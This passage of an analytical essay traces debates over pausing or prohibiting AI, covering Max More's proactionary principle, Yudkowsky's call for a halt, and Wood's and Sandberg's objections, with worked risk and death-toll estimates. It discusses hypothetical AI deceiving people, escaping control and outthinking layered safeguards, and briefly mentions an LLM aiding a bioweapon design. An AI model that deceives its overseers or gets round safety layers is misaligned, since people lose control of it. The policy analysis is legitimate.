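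The same claim has come back in the argument over AI. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* sums up a version by the blogger Scott Alexander, who feared that campaigners would mostly slow down the United States and the friendliest, most careful companies, letting reckless ones build advanced AI first. This is a serious objection to a halt that binds only those who choose to comply. It doesn't apply to a halt that binds everyone, so the dispute returns to whether anyone could enforce one.

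The documents suggest that this stance had limited influence. By his own account, Yudkowsky's pro-technology upbringing made him slow to question his plan to build AI quickly. For Bostrom, the documents show only a similarity in how he counted the losses from delay, and he reached the opposite conclusion about what those losses justified. When either of them wrote specifically about banning technologies, he argued that others would not comply and that the order of inventions mattered. No document shows that they gave these reasons to hide a dislike of regulation.

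A person whose real objection is enforcement ought to support a halt once it looks enforceable. Bostrom did so in 2002 with his plan for the assemblers, though he supported only a temporary restriction on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky now wants a halt, and *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an If Anyone Builds It page connected with his 2025 book, rejects both practical objections, that it matters whether good or bad people build superintelligence and that stopping is impossible. This fits the view that enforcement had been his reason all along, but he also came to think that making such a machine safe was far harder than he had hoped, and that alone could have changed his mind.

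## What has the principle meant in the argument over pausing AI?

The extropians' old argument about moratoriums became a practical one in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risks, published an open letter proposing a pause in AI development. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It asked them to spend the pause writing safety rules that outside experts would audit. It also asked governments to make companies liable for harm their AI caused. By 6 April the letter had more than 14,000 signatures.

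Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME that month, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing. He wanted a complete shutdown, possibly for decades, and governments willing to bomb data centres that carried on.

### More's case against a pause

More replied within days in *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress*. *AI Apocalypse*, by fellow transhumanist Cannon (2023), quoted and summarised the essay. More called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and thought that tougher measures, such as bombing data centres and jailing people for working on AI, were worse. As in his answer to Joy, he argued that countries such as China and Russia would probably carry on developing AI, and that a pause would hold back medical research and life extension.

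He also said that people have been predicting global disasters for centuries and have always been wrong, so he wanted strong evidence before anyone took a new prediction seriously. Ronald Bailey of *Reason*, a keynote participant at the 2004 summit, made the same argument in the summer of 2023. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) wrote that human beings are terrible at foresight, "especially apocalyptic foresight".

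The record of past predictions is decent evidence about predicted famines and shortages, because survivors would have written down any that came true. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction. Every generation that looks back will therefore find only false alarms about extinction, however large the danger was.

More also made a newer argument, that companies would keep making computer chips during a pause, so laboratories could make a sudden jump when training resumed. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every six months, and laboratories normally train a bigger model after each doubling. After an eighteen-month pause, they could go straight to a model with eight times the computing power of the last one. It would arrive no earlier than without the pause,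 but nobody would have learned from the two models in between.

This is Wildavsky's argument for trial and error applied to AI. It seems to me a good argument against a long pause that ends abruptly, but it is a poor one against the letter's six-month pause, which on the same figures would skip one model at most. Governments could also avoid the jump by limiting how fast laboratories scaled up after a pause.

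More did accept some limits. He opposed connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems, wanted reasonable transparency from the industry, and preferred special-purpose AI to general AI. He also suggested that companies keep some of their research confidential so that bad actors would catch up more slowly. That is hard to reconcile with the 2005 version of his principle, in which he called for an open process that included everyone a decision might affect. A company could publish what it knows about a model's dangers and keep secret how the model was built, but the company would decide which information belonged in each category.

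The preference for special-purpose AI matters more. A program that predicts how molecules behave in the body could speed up research on ageing without being any good at politics or hacking. If such programs can do most of the medical work, a ban on general superintelligence would lead to far fewer deaths than More's complaint about moratoriums implies.

More also doubted that a superintelligent AI would harm people. He cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. If an AI can write 100 programs or build 10 houses in a day, while a team of people can write one program or build one house, the AI gives up ten programs for each house it builds. It does better to buy houses from the people for five programs each, and the people gain too.

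But this shows only that the AI would rather buy houses than build them. It may do better still by taking the people's land and materials to run more copies of itself, which could also build the houses. More had a second argument in case people had no comparative advantage left. He thought there would probably be many AIs with conflicting goals, so people had greatly exaggerated the threat from a single dominant machine.

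### Multiplying and adding

In *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, an essay from the same year, More argued that critics of AI should give its enormous benefits as much attention as its dangers. David Wood, the futurist who had preferred Cascio's idea of reversibility to both principles, replied in *The rise of AI* (2023), objecting to how More had estimated the danger.

More had borrowed from the writer Rohit Krishnan a list of eight conditions that AI would have to meet to destroy humanity. It would need to have real intelligence, pursue goals of its own, be able to act in the world, escape control, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself, and deceive people. If all eight must hold, the chance of disaster is the product of their probabilities, and that product will usually be very small. Wood replied that disaster could come in many ways. Somebody might misconfigure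 or hack an AI, it might have a design flaw, it might meet conditions its makers never anticipated, or several AIs might interact badly. He thought people should add the probabilities of these routes.

An invented calculation shows how much the method affects the result. If each of the eight conditions has a 50% chance of holding and the conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

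| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Eight independent conditions, each 50% likely | 0.4% |
| Three of the eight turn out to be unnecessary | 3% |
| The eight go together: 50% for the first, then 90% for each one if the earlier ones hold | 24% |
| The first route at 0.4%, plus three separate routes at 2%, 3% and 5% | 10% |

The second row is plausible because several of the conditions don't seem necessary for a catastrophe. Many AIs could be involved rather than one, and engineers could build a dangerous machine that never improves itself. The third row accounts for dependence between the conditions. An intelligent AI is more likely to pursue goals, and one that pursues goals is more likely to deceive people who get in the way. Each condition could still have a 50% chance on its own, but the combined chance is about sixty times higher than in the first row.

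The last row is Wood's method. Adding the four figures is not strictly correct, because it double-counts cases where two routes happen together. The exact answer is 10.1% rather than 10.4%, so the error is trivial here, but it would not be if the routes were more likely.

Either method can mislead. Someone who wants a low estimate can split one story into twenty conditions, and someone who wants a high one can list twenty stories and give each a 1% chance. Wood's routes to disaster at least describe things that already go wrong with software. They also weaken one of More's reassurances. More expected many competing AIs to make disaster less likely, but Wood lists interactions between AIs as one way it could happen.

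The difference matters a lot for a pause. About 100,000 people a day die of causes related to ageing. Suppose, very favourably to More, that advanced AI would end these deaths on the day it arrived and that a six-month pause would delay it by six months. About 18 million people would then die because of the pause, or 0.23% of the eight billion now alive. If only living people count, the pause is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.23 percentage points. If that chance is 0.4% without a pause, the pause would have to remove more than half of it, which seems a lot to expect from six months. If it is 10%, the pause would only have to reduce it to about 9.8%.

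### More's answer

More replied to Wood in a comment three days later. He conceded that he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach" and said that, after explaining it, he had listed his own factors as obstacles to disaster without multiplying them. He still thought the approach mostly suited the specific scenario he was addressing, in which AI wipes out humanity, but he agreed that adding made a lot of sense for the full range of AI risks.

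The concession was honest, but it leaves out part of Wood's point. There may also be several routes to the extinction scenario, and their probabilities would still add up. More's list of obstacles has the same weakness as the multiplied version, because an obstacle to one route may not block another.

Wood had also accused More of offering only two choices, to stop AI or to rush ahead. Wood compared the future to a fertile valley across a dangerous river, and suggested that travellers look for a safer crossing or build a bridge. More replied that he had never wanted AI as fast as possible without safety measures, and that the last part of his essay listed measures that would slow development compared with doing nothing. He wrote that his principle begins with a presumption in favour of freedom to innovate, but does not tell people to avoid caution.

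He was right about that, and the quoted measures are real. More wanted to hold the creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability law (including product recalls), property and contract law, insurance, and other ways of compensating people for accidents. The Future of Life Institute had also asked for liability, so he and the people he called doomers agreed on at least one policy.

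Recall is useful but works for only some AI. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the company's own computers. Many systems, though, let people download the model's files, and the company can't get those copies back. Since More relied on recall, he might have treated the two kinds of release differently.

Wood's last objection was that regulation should depend on the size of the possible failure. He saw merit in allowing mistakes that cause local "harm", because people learn from them, but he wanted a different mentality where a mistake could cause global "ruin". This was a milder version of an argument Yudkowsky had made to More in 2005. More replied that all of Wood's suggestions, such as studying ruinous scenarios and looking at where past regulation had worked, were compatible with his own. He also said that the proactionary approach applies to every AI risk,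 which does not address the distinction between harm and ruin.

He was much more definite about institutions. A major aim of his essay was to avoid a central Department of AI, which he said was the first thing most people think of. He thought such agencies nearly always produce the harmful kind of regulation, and cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, as a classic example. He recommended the work of Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied how officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the agency meant to supervise them.

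These two dangers would have opposite effects. Officials who fear blame will refuse too much, as Kazman said of the FDA. Officials captured by the biggest AI companies would refuse those companies very little, though they might keep smaller rivals out. Max More could fear both, but capture is mainly a reason to expect a regulator to be too weak, and the companies would keep their influence without a regulator. Wood did not explain who would make laboratories look for the bridge instead of wading in.

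### Brakes on the singularity

By 2025 More was also arguing that the upheaval would be slower than either side expected. He published *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, in June, and a sequel, *The Non-Singular Singularity*, in August. He did not want anyone to slow AI deliberately, because he thought society already had plenty of brakes on it.

More expected economic and organisational obstacles to slow progress. Factories and offices took a long time to benefit from electricity and personal computers, because owners had to replace old equipment and change how people worked. A shared customer database is useless if salespeople refuse to give their leads to colleagues they distrust. Differing national regulations and people's suspicion of new technology would cause further delays. More also doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence,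 since a faster machine doesn't necessarily understand harder problems. He expected a surge of progress instead of an explosion.

A reader commented on the August essay that American productivity had grown by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, the opposite of what one would expect in the run-up to a singularity. Someone, apparently More, replied that growth was indeed not speeding up and that he saw no sign yet that AI had changed this. He added that many enthusiasts expect a sudden break in the trend, so slow growth in the past does not refute them. That seems fair, but it also makes their forecast hard to test, because no amount of slow growth before the break would contradict it.

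If More is right about the brakes, people have more time to notice and correct mistakes, which makes trial and error look safer. But the brakes he described mostly slow useful work. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its lawyers before an AI can read its scans, while a criminal who wants help with a weapon needs no one's approval. Harmful uses could therefore arrive faster than good ones.

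Regulation is also an odd item on the list. More had spent two decades arguing that slow regulators cause deaths, and now he gave their slowness as a reason to be calm about AI. He can believe both, but each regulation he succeeded in removing would weaken his argument for calm.

Obstacles to progress also affect the death toll in More's argument. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco, an old friend from the mailing list, describes him as having become more cautious about the short term. More doubted that large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, would soon lead to superintelligence or solve ageing, and he expected regulation and culture to slow the adoption of new technology. He recommended biostasis, the preservation of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them, partly because medical breakthroughs might not arrive in time for his generation.

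Slow adoption does not by itself make a delay harmless, because a delay pushes back the whole process, including the slow part, as Kazman said of new drugs. The harm depends on what is slow. If the cure for ageing has to wait mainly for clinical trials and cautious doctors, that process can continue while the laboratories stop training bigger models, and a six-month pause might delay the cure by only a few weeks. The 18 million deaths in the calculation would then fall to perhaps two or three million. More's case against a pause therefore gets weaker the longer he expects causes outside the laboratories to hold up the cure.

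### The discussion of January 2026

On 22 December 2025 Natasha Vita-More invited members of an extropian discussion group to hear her and three longtime friends disagree about AI. Vita-More (2025), in *AI and Human Change*, complained that the debate had shrunk to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration". In the invitation, she contrasted Yudkowsky's call for a global halt with More's proactionary principle, and said that Sandberg would offer analytical caution and she would offer a theory of how people and AI might evolve together.

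They met online on 9 January 2026, without a moderator, for Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation. The organisers released an edited recording later that month. *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, gives the fullest written account.

More argued that people who count the risk of building AI must also count the risk of not building it. He said that everyone alive is dying of ageing, and that if advanced AI could prevent this, blocking it would cause deaths. He had made the same argument in reply to Joy a quarter of a century earlier. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who builds a superintelligence as a "black box", a system whose workings its makers can't understand, will kill everyone. He thought any opaque method, not just LLMs, would end in much the same way. After watching how people had handled the technology so far, he had become more pessimistic about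 transparent methods too.

More found this a compelling story but not a proof. He thought the scenarios in Yudkowsky's book assumed their conclusion, and did not see why many AIs with different training and pressures would all turn against people. Some might settle for a good-enough result or accept trade-offs.

This exchange grew out of the old dispute over the burden of proof. More wanted proof from the person calling for a halt. Yudkowsky wanted the builders to understand their machine before they switched it on, and he thought a well-behaved early AI proved very little, because it couldn't show whether the machine would still be on people's side once it was vastly smarter. If he is right, builders cannot meet his standard by testing, and More's trial and error will give reassuring results until the trial that matters, when the AI is vastly smarter.

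Yudkowsky replied to the point about the variety of AIs that a machine with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will treat you as a machine with one would. Bill Gates wants many different things, he said, but he will not give you a billion dollars. This is a good answer to the idea that complicated goals make an AI kind. It is a weaker argument that everyone dies, because Gates doesn't kill strangers. He may refrain out of decency, or because the law and other people would stop him, and the dispute was over whether anything similar would restrain a superintelligence.

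More doubted that the danger was close because he thought LLMs were running short of good training data and had not done anything truly novel. The claim about novelty was out of date before the end of the year, because AI had by then solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### A treaty with bombs

Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who built AI despite an agreement not to. He imagined that the United States and China agree that nobody will build it, and North Korea goes ahead. The two powers then bomb its data centres with conventional weapons, because they fear AI more than they fear North Korea's nuclear weapons. Mindplex's reviewer, who belongs to the pro-AI camp, writes that Yudkowsky would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

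More objected that only a global authoritarian regime could really prevent AI, and he regarded such a regime as an existential threat to human freedom. Yudkowsky's example does not quite answer this objection, because it deals with one government that everybody can see, while More was worried about the surveillance of ordinary people.

The more places where people could break a ban, the more surveillance it needs. Inspectors can watch a few hundred enormous data centres without most people noticing, but if a laptop can train a dangerous system, they would have to watch everyone's laptop, and More's fear is justified. Sandberg pointed out that AI is becoming more efficient and needs less equipment, which makes it harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. A ban would therefore probably need to become more intrusive each year. That is a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a short pause,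 though More makes it against both.

Sandberg sided with neither of them. He thought nobody could ever prove a messy system perfectly safe, but that several layers of imperfect protection might be enough. Safety engineers compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Suppose five layers each stop 90% of dangerous events. If they fail independently, one event in 100,000 gets through. With 10,000 dangerous events a year, the chance of at least one getting through would be nearly 10% a year, and Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail.

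The assumption of independence is the larger problem. A clever adversary, unlike an accident, looks for holes, and one trick that fooled all five layers would make the other figures meaningless. Sandberg's approach looks much better for human criminals and today's AI than for a machine that outthinks its guards. He seemed to be thinking largely of criminals and current AI. He told the others he had nearly synthesised a biological weapon with an LLM's help, presumably meaning a design rather than a physical substance, and he considered malicious users a more concrete near-term danger than superintelligence.

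He also distinguished threats that need control from above, such as nuclear weapons, from threats that many separate defenders can handle, such as computer viruses, and put AI somewhere in between. More and Kurzweil had always reasoned from threats like viruses, while Yudkowsky reasons from threats like nuclear weapons, so this distinction may describe their disagreement better than optimism and pessimism do.

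Yudkowsky was friendlier to another transhumanist project, making people more intelligent. He had some hope for it because many humans start out kind, and one can check whether they stay kind as they become smarter. He was also fairly receptive to Sandberg's interest in copying human brains into software, and suggested that a hundred extremely paranoid copies could modify one of their number, watch what happened and proceed carefully from there. In 2008 he had refused to rely on enhancement coming first because AI might overtake it. A halt to AI would remove that difficulty, and he now wants one partly to make room for enhancement, which More has no obvious reason to dislike.

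Yudkowsky told the others that they disagreed about predictions, not values. This is mostly right, since none of them wants AI to wipe out humanity. But More had told Joy that better odds of survival might not justify relinquishment, and someone who believes that will resist a worldwide ban at a level of danger where Yudkowsky would accept one, even if they agree on every forecast.

The Human+ AI Project, Vita-More's page about the event, later presented her side of the argument. It called Yudkowsky's position extreme, described his metaphors as weak foundations that ignore feedback and oversight, and accused him of treating speculation as prediction. The complaint about certainty is reasonable, since the title of his book includes the claim that everyone dies. But the case for a halt does not require certainty, because on the figures used earlier, a 10% chance of extinction would be enough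 to justify one.

### Who has to prove what now

Opponents of superintelligence have changed their demands since 2023. The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition with no fixed end. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* (2025), a debate on the proposal between the institute's Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, gives the two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and public buy-in.

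This reverses More's rule. The table compares what each would tell a laboratory that wanted to build a superintelligence.

| What people know or want | More's rule | The 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists agree it is safe, and the public wants it | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Scientists agree it is safe, but the public does not want it | Go ahead | Stop |
| Scientists disagree | Go ahead, with liability for harm | Stop |
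| Scientists agree it would probably be a catastrophe | Restrict it in proportion to the danger | Stop |

Scientists currently disagree, so the third row matters most. The second row shows a difference unrelated to risk. Max More wanted decision makers to rely on science rather than popular perception, so public reluctance alone would not be a reason to stop a technology. Under the Statement, people could reject a perfectly safe superintelligence because they did not want to live with one. Kass's council raised a similar question about ageless bodies in 2003, and More's principle still has no clause that addresses it.

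More might fairly ask how scientists could reach a consensus about a machine nobody is allowed to build. Research on weaker systems might eventually persuade most of them if Sandberg is right that layers of protection can be good enough. But if Yudkowsky is right that weak systems reveal little about strong ones, that research would not produce a consensus, and the prohibition would in practice be permanent. The Statement therefore suits Yudkowsky better than its wording suggests.

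The Statement is also much narrower than the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, which covered all human activity. A person could accept More's rule for drugs, crops and ordinary AI and still support a prohibition on superintelligence, just as the common law Kazman admired treated a man walking a lion differently from a man walking a dog. The AI governance paper *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* reconciles only the weak forms of the two approaches, so it is little help with a prohibition that lasts until there is a consensus, which is a strong form of precaution.

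In September 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". More's approach relies on people learning from small failures, but the word "another" implies that they have already had such warnings and carried on.

The coalition has also widened. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, include the Future of Life Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Fuller predicted that attitudes to risk would replace the division between left and right, and this alliance is better evidence for him than anything in the arguments over fracking. But it shows only that such groups can agree about AI, and they may agree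 about little else.

A July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, is closer to something More could discuss. The group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Because the delay has an end date, officials could estimate the harm it would do. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and immediately end all deaths from ageing, about 365 million people, or 4.6% of everyone alive, would die because of the ten-year wait. Counting only living people, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 4.6 percentage points. Somebody who believed the 0.4% estimate of extinction risk could never justify a delay of more than about ten months, while somebody who shared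 Yudkowsky's view of the risk could easily justify all ten years.
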